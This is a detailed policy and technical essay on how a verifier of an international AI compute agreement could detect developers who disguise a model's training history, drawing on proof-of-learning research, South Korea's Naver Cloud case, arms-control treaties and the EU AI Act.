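The simplest way to control false alarms is to rank the declared model among n honest ones by how suspicious they look. If an honest model would be equally likely to hold any rank, and the declared model looks more suspicious than all the others, the p-value is again 1/(n + 1). A false-positive rate of 1 percent therefore requires at least 99 honest models, and a rate of 0.01 percent requires at least 9,999. If the verifier uses a fixed threshold instead, it would have to test about 30,000 honest models without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the threshold's false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent.

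Existing collections are far smaller. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* used eight independently trained models to check that unrelated models look different. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database has 37 base models. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but only 78 were pretrained models, and the other 377 were derived from earlier ones. If the eight, 37 and 78 models were used as baselines for a rank test, the lowest possible p-values would be 11, 2.6 and 1.3 percent, respectively. Even these limits are optimistic, because some of the base models in such collections are closely related.

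Counting the 377 derived models wouldn't help much. Suppose a signal depends almost entirely on pretraining, and the verifier's baseline consists of 9,999 fine-tunes of one base model, all with nearly the same score. An honest model with a different base would score above all of them about half the time, yet the test would give it a p-value of 0.0001 whenever it did. If the baseline instead contained fine-tunes of 78 unrelated bases, an honest model with another unrelated base would have about a 1 in 79 chance of scoring above them all, however many fine-tunes each base had.

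Counting pairs of models can mislead in the same way. A set of 142 models forms 10,011 pairs, but one peculiar model affects 141 of them. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by the tokens they assign the highest probability, avoids this by shuffling the family labels of whole models, not of pairs, in its significance test. It also repeats the analysis with one family left out at a time, to see whether the result depends on any of them. The AUC for telling related from unrelated pairs was 0.859 with all families included, and ranged from 0.820 without the Pythia models to 0.903 when a different family was left out.

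Training the missing models at full scale would take far too long. In the invented case, training one honest model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take the developer's cluster 30 days, so training 9,999 of them would take more than 800 years. Training small models is feasible, but the verifier would have to show that their scores vary in the same way as those of large models. They may not, since the variation among Khilar's clean fine-tunes differed even between two small models. The size of the weight differences stayed within about 5 percent of the typical value in one model, but ranged from 40 percent below to 27 percent above in the other.

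Fine-tunes of one base do count if the verifier has a trustworthy checkpoint from just before the suspected disguise and asks only whether the change since then is unusual for a fine-tune of that model. Honest fine-tunes from the same checkpoint are then the right comparison, much as Tian compared replies to the same conversation. A run of 10 billion tokens takes the same cluster only 45 minutes, so 99 runs would take about three days and 9,999 about ten months.

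Those runs would have to cover the range of data, learning rates and methods that honest developers use. Repeating one recipe with 9,999 random seeds would measure only the variation between seeds, and neither of Khilar's false alarms came from a change of seed. The verifier also has to know that the models in its baseline are honest. Public labels can be wrong, as with the Pythia model whose documentation named the wrong training data. A few disguised models in the baseline would make disguises look normal and therefore harder to detect.

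### What theory can replace

A verifier doesn't need honest models to test whether a checkpoint is related to the declared model, or whether the model retains traces of the declared data order. Both tests use shuffling, and their false-alarm rates follow from the symmetry behind it. With 9,999 shuffled copies of one model, the ancestry test can reach a p-value of 0.0001, whereas a rank test would need 9,999 honest models to reach the same value.

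No comparable symmetry is known for honesty. Reordering hidden units doesn't show how the same model would have looked after a different amount of training, or after honest post-training instead of a disguising fine-tune, so the verifier needs real models for those comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues' method starts with a pool of possible ancestors and repeatedly picks out any that is unusually close to the suspect model. They prove a limit on how often it misses a true ancestor, but not on how often it names a false one. They calculate the p-value by assuming that, when the pool contains no ancestor, every candidate is equally close to the suspect. Unrelated models probably aren't equally close, judging by CKA scores that ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. With enough test prompts, the method could detect such a difference and wrongly name an unrelated model as an ancestor.

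Theory can at least show how much uncertainty a small baseline adds. In the earlier example with two signals, a model that scored −2 on one and 0 on the other had a p-value of about 0.00003. That calculation treated the averages, spreads and correlation of honest models as known. If the verifier had instead estimated them from 20 honest models and got the same figures, Hotelling's T² test, which allows for the estimation error, would give a p-value of 0.0015, more than 50 times as high. With ten honest models, it would give 0.01. Both p-values are valid only if honest scores follow a bell curve. An accusation would depend on that being true of extreme scores, and 20 models are far too few to check it there.

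## What do training records add to the evidence in the weights?

A training record lets a verifier test a developer's account without a large baseline of honest models. The verifier repeats parts of the declared training and checks whether they lead to the declared weights. Upstage answered its accuser by showing logs and checkpoints, but a developer could make up a log that others can only read. A log is much stronger evidence if someone else can re-run the training it describes.

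Researchers call the full record a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings (including the code and random seeds), and the checkpoints saved along the way. Anyone with suitable chips can start from one checkpoint, train on the next stretch of data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The ordered data would also let a verifier test the final model for traces of the training order.

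### From stolen models to compute limits

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) originally proposed the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let a company that outsources training check that its contractors had done the work. The trainer logs checkpoints and the examples in each batch, and the verifier re-runs whichever steps it chooses. A thief has only the final weights, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from those takes at least as much computation as training does.

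Other researchers soon found ways to forge training records with less computation. Some invented data to fit the checkpoints they wanted to report, and others exploited the fact that a verifier can practically re-run only a few segments (the stretches of training between checkpoints).

Compute limits make the problem harder because, as Shavit points out, a developer hiding a violation, unlike a thief, knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original training. He therefore proposes that chips save random snapshots during training and that the developer supply a transcript leading to each snapshot an inspector finds. Each run must also start from weights that a public random generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise, the invented developer could report its 30 trillion tokens as three separate runs of 10 trillion, presenting the final weights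 of one run as the initial weights of the next.

Choi and colleagues then looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. Their main one relies on a model's tendency to overfit briefly to whatever it has just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization = average loss of W on held-out texts − loss of W on d.

A text's memorization is how far its loss falls below the average loss on held-out texts. If the held-out average is 3.2 and a training text has a loss of 3.1, its memorization is 0.1. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment, the data used between two checkpoints, peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. A made-up checkpoint would lack this peak. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end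 of training, when the learning rate is low, which is also when a disguising fine-tune takes place.

Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run. For the 10 trillion tokens that the invented developer declared, that is about nine hours on its own cluster.

The memorization test can show that the developer used the declared data, but not that it used nothing else. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, memorization looked normal, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment. Adding only 5 percent more data had the same effect on the weights when the data was computer code. They acknowledge that their checks would miss modest additions in a few segments and small direct changes to the weights.

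The random seed for training can be computed from a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the whole dataset. The seed determines both the initial weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so the developer can't adjust the data later to steer the weights.

### How many segments to re-run

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, worked out the odds for a verifier who re-runs random segments. If a developer fabricated a share s of the segments, and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

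1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If 10 percent of the segments in a training record are fabricated, a verifier who re-runs 29 segments chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fabricated segment. In experiments, the verifier re-ran ten segments. Of the training runs with 10 percent of segments fabricated, 31 to 49 percent passed, depending on the type of network, while the formula predicts at most 35 percent. No run passed when half of its segments were fabricated. The largest of these networks had about 500,000 parameters.

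They also tried to detect fabricated runs from the statistics the trainer reported for each step, without re-running any training. Their detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, close to chance, because the forger had copied the numbers from real training.

Random checks will probably miss a false stretch of the record if it is short. A record of 10 trillion tokens, cut into segments of 10 billion, has 1,000 segments. If only the last one is false, 29 random draws would include it about 3 percent of the time. A verifier looking for a disguise should therefore always re-run the end of the record. Re-running the last 10 billion tokens would take about three days on a cluster a hundredth the size of the developer's.

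### Leaving the disguise out

Suppose the hypothetical developer files its genuine record of the first 10 trillion tokens, adds some ordinary post-training, and omits both the other 20 trillion tokens and the disguising fine-tune. One check in Choi and colleagues' protocol is whether the transcript ends in the declared weights. This transcript would not, and the verifier could find that out without training anything.

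The developer might claim that the declared post-training led from the 10-trillion-token checkpoint to the final weights. The verifier would then re-run that stage and compute

error = distance from the re-run's result to the declared weights / distance the re-run moved the weights.

An honest segment should give an error close to zero. Altaf's cosines suggest how large the error would be for a false one. If the overall length of the weights stayed the same, ordinary post-training moved them by at most 14 percent of that length, and the much longer training of the specialist models moved them by at least 89 percent. If the hidden 20 trillion tokens moved the invented model's weights as far as the specialist models' weights moved, the error would be at least 5.

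An honest developer can also have a gap in its record, perhaps because it lost a checkpoint or forgot to list a stage. It can usually supply what is missing, and the verifier can re-run that too. The developer in the example can't fill its gap truthfully without revealing the other 20 trillion tokens.

### Declaring it as ordinary post-training

The developer might instead declare the last 10 billion tokens of training under a harmless label, such as safety tuning. Every segment of that stage would then pass a re-run, because the training did happen.

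If a developer records the disguising fine-tune as safety tuning, the record has to include the checkpoint just before it, which is the undisguised model. This would give the verifier the late reference checkpoint it otherwise lacks, so it could measure the compute-revealing signature before and after the fine-tune. The verifier could also read the data. Safety tuning should involve dangerous requests and suitable answers, so the developer would have to explain 10 billion tokens of general web text. As a control, the verifier could fine-tune the same checkpoint on ordinary safety data and compare the change in the signature.

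Re-running a training stage cannot show why the developer chose its data. If the data is plausible and the control run changes the signature just as much, the verifier has no grounds to conclude that the stage was meant to disguise how the model was trained.

The checks are weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. Nobody can fix the order of that data in advance, so Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol.

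A developer that truthfully records the last stage also has to explain the checkpoint before it. A full and truthful explanation would reveal the 30 trillion tokens. Declaring the disguising fine-tune therefore helps the developer only if the verifier doesn't ask for pretraining records or the developer falsifies them.

### Inventing the whole record

Suppose a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens but claims to have used 10 trillion. To falsify the pretraining record, it needs to show a 10-trillion-token run that starts from the right random weights and ends at the model's actual weights. It could train a second model on 10 trillion tokens, but the record of that run would end at different weights.

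Choi and colleagues simulated a false training record by joining two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the data from before it. In a similar simulation, they hid the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints, but those checkpoints failed the memorization test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol, as described, would let a developer file segments from one run and submit the weights of another. To prevent this, each segment must start exactly where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the submitted weights.

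None of these defences is provably secure, so a verifier would want evidence the developer had not selected. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average. In the invented case, the last 40 days of the 90-day run were over the limit. A chip would save an average of four incriminating snapshots in that time, with only a 2 percent chance of saving none. If the cluster had 6,000 chips, only about 19 of them would have saved a snapshot during the 45-minute disguising fine-tune. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to find evidence of the hidden training than of the fine-tune meant to conceal it.

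A snapshot from day 80 should not match any point in the declared run, so the developer would have to attribute it to another run and supply a transcript for that run too.

Shavit estimated how much inspection this would take worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the threshold, and the invented run is 1.8 times the limit, so the verifier would have to set its threshold lower. The scheme also covers only chips the verifier knows about.

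### Committing to the weights before the tests

A developer that knew the verifier's tests in advance could keep fine-tuning until its weights passed them. The developer should therefore finalize its weights before the verifier chooses the tests.

A cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string, makes this possible without revealing the weights. The invented model's weights would fill about 200 gigabytes in a common format, and their hash could be 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer could publish the hash on Monday and learn on Tuesday which texts and measurements the verifier will use. On Wednesday it would hand over the weights, and the verifier would check that they match Monday's hash.

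The same order matters when verifiers choose which segments to re-run. Nguyen and colleagues propose drawing them with random numbers generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. They also warn against revealing the draws gradually during training, because after the last one the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Shavit adds that verifiers could build up secret collections of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret.

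A commitment made after the disguise only binds the developer to the disguised weights. Commitments are more useful if they start when training does. If the rules required a hash of a checkpoint every day, the hypothetical developer would have to file 60 more after reaching 10 trillion tokens, or explain why its cluster had produced no checkpoints. It could file hashes of false checkpoints, but it would have to create them before knowing which ones the verifier would test.

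### Why honest re-runs don't match exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Between 256 and 512, the bf16 format can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of AI services, explains that the order of additions can depend on the chip, the software and how busy the system is. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware. These tiny differences grow over many training steps.

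A verifier therefore has to allow some error. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran segments of their own honest training and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they found. For one type of network, the tolerance ranged from 5 to 84 percent of the distance a segment moved the weights. In one test, the trainer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment still passed because its error was 58 percent and the tolerance was 65 percent. A small undeclared change mixed into declared post-training could go unnoticed in the same way.

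*TAO* (2025) describes a finer approach that sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation and narrows any dispute to a single operation. Another option is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s. Large models often also need a second way of dividing the work among chips, and fixing the order cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent with that method.

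### Checking records without seeing them

Re-running a segment requires weights, data and code, which developers guard closely. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first submits only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the actual files onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed.

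*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a similar problem, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the company won't reveal. The system divides the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps and records hashes at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check, and a sealed-off part of a processor re-runs them and returns only the results. Jin and colleagues tested the system on several open models and report that training ran at close to normal speed. But they assume the customer can trust the hash of the original model, and a dispute over a disguise would be about that model's history. Rival governments might not trust the processor either.

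Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trusted chips. They let a developer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use one to prove a committed model's loss on text the verifier chose after the commitment. From tests of the main operations, they estimate that producing a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes under half a second. This would let a verifier measure the loss, one of its signals, without seeing the weights. But the proof covers only the finished weights, not how they were trained, so the developer of a disguised model could produce an equally valid one.

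Proving the training itself is far more expensive. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At 16 million tokens per step, the invented run would have nearly 1.9 million steps. Proving them all at Kaizen's speed would take more than 50 years, even for a network that small. Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

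Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the extra cost to the developer could be only 2 to 10 percent. In their design, the developer commits to hashes of intermediate results at every step. When challenged, it repeats the step on its own chips and proves only that a random sample of the numbers is correct. A sample of 4,605 numbers would almost certainly reveal an error that affected 1 percent of them. The proofs would also carry a running total,

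operations so far = previous total + operations in this step,

and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total passed the declared limit. That would expose the invented developer's lie directly, whatever it later did to the weights.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a network with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof in the arithmetic that AI chips use, since Kaizen's network had more than a million parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models such as DeepSeek-V4 that use only part of their weights for each token.

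They also recognise that a developer could file consistent hashes for computations that never took place. Their design therefore includes network taps, devices that record hashes of the data passing between machines, which give the verifier evidence from outside the developer's own records. The AI chips don't have to be trustworthy for this to work. Baker and colleagues explain that links between servers are easier to tap than individual chips, because the data moves at around 100 gigabytes a second rather than terabytes, but that these taps capture less of what the chips are doing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still list an open design for a tap that can keep up with this traffic among their unsolved problems.

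Chips could also count training operations themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. Together, these processors could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. This too is only a proposal, and early versions might have to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding such processors to existing chips or servers would take one to three years and making new chips two to five, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten. Choi and colleagues' checks need no new chips. A developer only has to set its data order and initial weights in the prescribed way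 and keep its checkpoints and seeds, so a verifier could ask for these records from the next training run onwards.

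## What could a verifier of an AI agreement do with a finding of disguise?

In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from its national AI model programme because part of the company's model used weights from China's Alibaba. Naver Cloud admitted the reuse, so the ministry could act without first proving where the weights came from. Two weeks before the decision, the head of Sionic AI had wrongly accused Upstage in the same programme.

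When the programme launched, the ministry asked for models that Korean teams had designed and pretrained themselves. Fine-tuned foreign models and models with licensing problems would not qualify, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. In early January, developers compared the weights of Naver's vision encoder, which turns images into signals the language model can use, with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98 percent.

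This was much better evidence than Upstage's accuser had, because subtracting the averages made almost no difference to the similarity.

Naver said it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder". It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said the language model, the "brain", was entirely its own work. It also said it had its own vision technology and could switch to it later.

Naver had not disguised the reuse. Its public technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), names Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the encoder's architecture. At the ministry's briefing on 15 January, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver had also stated in its technical report that it used an existing model's weights, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Ryu said the core requirement was that a team start from newly initialized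 weights and do the training itself. Scores alone would have eliminated only another company, NC AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver accepted the decision, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

Because Naver admitted the reuse, the ministry didn't have to defend a threshold, a baseline or a false-alarm rate. The dispute was instead about the rule, which was vague. About a week before the decision, a ministry official said the ministry had set no specific criteria for training "from scratch", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) adds that the original guidelines did not explicitly rule out external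 components. A limit on training compute could cause a similar dispute if it didn't specify whether inherited training counts.

The two sides also seem to have disagreed about a fact that the weights could help settle. Ryu said that Naver had kept the encoder weights frozen, meaning it didn't update them. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* says that the encoder stayed unfrozen throughout training. If two sets of weights have the same length and a cosine of 0.9951, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.9951), or about 10 percent of that length. A frozen copy would have a cosine of almost exactly 1, since rounding changes weights far less than that. The reported similarity therefore fits further training better than a frozen copy. Ryu may have had a different model in mind, because he also mentioned an audio encoder and the technical report describes only a vision encoder. Further training wouldn't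 have satisfied a rule that requires new initial weights, but it would have weakened the ministry's claim that Naver had used the weights as they were.

Naver explained that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Alibaba's, but the ministry disregarded this because the evaluation was already under way. The company could have filed an objection within ten days. A developer accused of disguising how a model was trained would probably deny everything, and the verifier would need to hear its explanation before deciding. The ministry has kept the originality check. In the programme's second evaluation, ten outside experts again checked the models against a minimum standard, according to the Korean news report *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (Seo, 2026).

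### Can concealment be an offence in itself?

The Korean ministry objected to where the weights came from. An AI agreement could also forbid developers from hiding how they trained a model, whether or not the training broke a limit. This would help a verifier, because finished weights are better evidence of an undeclared stage of training than of how many tokens the developer used.

Arms control treaties have included bans on concealment. In the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and other equipment a state uses to watch another from outside. Under the text reproduced by the National Academies, neither side had to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. Article XV of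 SALT II, signed in 1979, contains the same rule and exception, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A side that hid a permitted missile could therefore break the treaty without exceeding any limit on missiles.

An AI agreement would need a similar exception for ordinary practices such as quantization, merging and preference training. But a dishonest developer could use one of those practices to disguise how it trained a model. The verifier would then have to show that the concealment was deliberate, and the model's weights are poor evidence of intent.

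The two governments had trouble telling concealment from routine work even with physical objects. The United States put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to protect construction and modernization work from the weather. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually changed how it used them. The State Department described the dispute in a 1978 compliance report, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* analyses the allegations in that report.

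The closest parallel to a model's weights is telemetry, the data that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to learn what its missiles could do. SALT II allowed a side to encrypt its telemetry unless the encryption impeded verification of the treaty. Edward Rowny, who represented the US military chiefs in the talks, calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. By his account, the Soviet side promised not to encrypt anything that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to let the provisions cover what the Americans wanted to see. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet encryption was impeding verification, a charge the Soviet government rejected.

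START I, signed in 1991, had a simpler rule. Each side had to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests and give the other side recordings afterwards. Neither side could encrypt the data, except on a small yearly quota of flights, so nobody had to prove why a side had encrypted a signal or that the encryption had made verification harder.

An AI agreement could make the same change. It could require developers to file the weights from before and after every training stage, rather than ban fine-tuning a model "to mislead a verifier", which would require proof of the developer's purpose. The invented developer would break the filing rule by leaving out the checkpoint from just before its last 10 billion tokens, whatever it said the tokens were for. An honest developer who lost the checkpoint would break the rule too, so the penalty for a missing file should probably be much lighter than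 the penalty for exceeding the limit.

SALT II also had ways to avoid arguments about what was inside a weapon. If a country had tested one launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for such missiles. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft, a type also built as heavy bombers, visible differences within six months to show that they couldn't do a bomber's job. In both cases the country had to make ambiguous equipment distinguishable or accept the less favourable count. An AI agreement could similarly count a model with an unexplained training stage as over the limit until its developer supplied the missing records, though nobody appears to have worked out how such a rule would handle honest mistakes.

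European Union law instead penalises false information. Under the AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce serious risks, though the Act doesn't cap training at that amount. A company that had used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore already have a reason to declare 6 × 10²⁴.

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is also the maximum for breaking the Act's main rules on these models. The Commission has been able to evaluate models and impose these fines since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access,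 and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Because negligence is enough, the Commission would have to show only that the declared figure was wrong and that the invented developer should have known, not that it meant to deceive anyone. A suspicious fine-tune could lead the Commission to ask for the figure and the records behind it, but the fine would be for the false answer. A developer that altered its weights but gave the true number of tokens would not have supplied misleading information about its compute.

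### From a question to a formal finding

Under both SALT II and the AI Act, a government can ask questions before it makes an accusation. Article XVII of the treaty assigned "situations which may be considered ambiguous" to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. Either side could volunteer information, and the Commission also dealt with cases where one side had unintentionally impeded verification. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and go on to a formal request for information, an evaluation of the model, and an order to restrict or withdraw it.

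Nobody appears to have published a similar procedure for a suspected disguise. The table is a proposal for one.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | How an honest developer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | One measurement that is unusual among honest models | Name the practice that caused it |
| Demand for checkpoints | An answer that doesn't explain the measurement | Supply the weights from before and after the stage |
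| Re-running of segments | Missing checkpoints, or weights that moved further than the declared training should move them | Supply the data, code and settings |
| On-site inspection | A failed re-run, or a refusal to allow one | Open its chip logs and let inspectors interview staff |
| Formal finding | A failed re-run, plus records or physical evidence that point the same way | Contest the evidence before an independent panel |

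Each step does more harm than the one before if the developer is innocent, so it needs better evidence. Let p be the probability that the developer disguised its model, B the benefit of taking a step against a guilty developer, and C the harm of taking it against an innocent one. The step is worth taking if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

If asking a guilty developer a private question does 20 times as much good as asking an innocent one does harm, the question is worth asking when the probability of guilt is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If publicly accusing an innocent developer does 99 times as much harm as accusing a guilty one does good, an accusation is worth making only when that probability is above 99 percent.

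Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of models are disguised, and that a poor test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest models. Only about 15 percent of the models it flags would be disguised. A signal this weak would easily justify a question but would fall far short of justifying an accusation.

The developer's answer can be better evidence than the original signal. With the stricter test from earlier, which flags only 1 percent of honest models, a flagged model has a 48 percent chance of being disguised, or odds of 90 to 99. Suppose the verifier asks for the checkpoint from just before the last training stage, and 95 percent of honest developers can supply a convincing one but only 5 percent of dishonest developers can. If the developer fails to supply one, the odds of disguise rise by a factor of 19 and the probability rises to 95 percent. If the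 developer succeeds, the probability drops to about 5 percent.

If the probability of disguise is 95 percent, the verifier has good reason to re-run the declared post-training from the last checkpoint on file. If the re-run fails for 99 percent of disguised models and 1 percent of honest ones, a failure raises that probability to 99.9 percent.

That figure assumes the two failures are independent for honest developers, which they often won't be. A company with a badly organised archive might be unable to find a checkpoint and also hand over the wrong data for the re-run. The verifier should find out whether one innocent mistake could explain both failures before it multiplies the odds. The verifier also has no real data yet on how often honest developers lose checkpoints. A trial period with voluntary declarations would be a cheap way to collect some.

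A verifier can question a developer on weak evidence only if the question stays private. With the poor test, a verifier who checked 10,000 models would question 585 developers, 495 of them honest. If each question reached the press, many of those companies would have to defend themselves in public, as Upstage did. C would then be much larger, and the verifier would need better evidence before asking.

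By asking questions, the verifier also warns a guilty developer, which might delete the checkpoint or prepare a false one. The verifier should already hold hashes of the weights and records, or require the developer to preserve everything before telling it what looks wrong. The verifier can also ask for the whole history of the last training stages without saying which measurement was unusual. A developer will find it harder to invent an explanation that fits if it doesn't know whether the problem is quantization damage or the model's memory of the training order.

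Some developers might refuse to answer or to open their records. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a refusal indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option seems safer for a suspected disguise, because a company might refuse to protect its trade secrets. The agreement would first have to offer a confidential way to comply, such as a re-run on chips that both sides trust.

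The agreement should also set tolerances in advance. SALT II counted a missile as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from those of an existing type. Honest training doesn't give exactly the same result when re-run, so an AI agreement would need to set how large a mismatch it allows. Otherwise the two sides would argue about the tolerance after seeing the result.

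A formal finding should claim only what the evidence supports. A failed re-run shows that the declared training does not produce the declared weights. It doesn't show that the developer exceeded 10²⁵ operations or meant to deceive anyone. A finding that the declaration was incomplete might be enough for a penalty, if the agreement makes an incomplete declaration an offence.

Baker and colleagues also recommend caution with verification tools that can enforce rules directly, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same safeguard would be sensible for a finding of disguise, because if a single government both chose the tests and announced the verdict, the accused state could easily dismiss a statistical finding as politically motivated.

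### How much weight can evidence from the model bear?

The large studies of AI verification published in 2025 focus mainly on chips, data centres and people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself. None of the six depends on examining finished weights for signs of a false training history.

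In the invented example, the cluster ran for 90 days, but the declared 10 trillion tokens account for only 30 of them. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would use power measurements to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, then check whether the declared work added up to that total. They would find about 60 days of heavy computing with no declared purpose, and no change to the finished weights would alter the power readings. The developer could claim that the chips were serving customers or training another model, but it would have to support that claim with records.

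Harack and colleagues also prioritise chips, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential calculations. The separate data centre would also be a suitable place to test a model's weights without letting inspectors take a copy.

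Both studies leave room for weaker kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues would add supplementary evidence such as satellite images, and Harack and colleagues say that verifiers must often combine tools because every tool has flaws. Weight tests would fit that role. Their errors should be mostly independent of a power meter's errors, since an odd but honest choice of training data could cause errors in several weight tests without creating 60 days of unexplained electricity use. A verifier who already has a weight test therefore gains more from a power record than from another weight test.

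Weight tests would be most valuable where chip monitoring has gaps. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If inspectors missed some of those sites, the model itself might be the only evidence of the extra training they could examine. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

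The success of whistleblower programmes probably depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and the success of interviews on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Weight tests could make interviews more useful. If a test pointed to an undeclared training stage after pretraining, inspectors could ask engineers separately who had run it, on which machines and with what data. Inconsistent answers would be informative even if the test result could never support an accusation.

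### Where international talks stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the compute used to train AI models, so no international verifier has the powers described here. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

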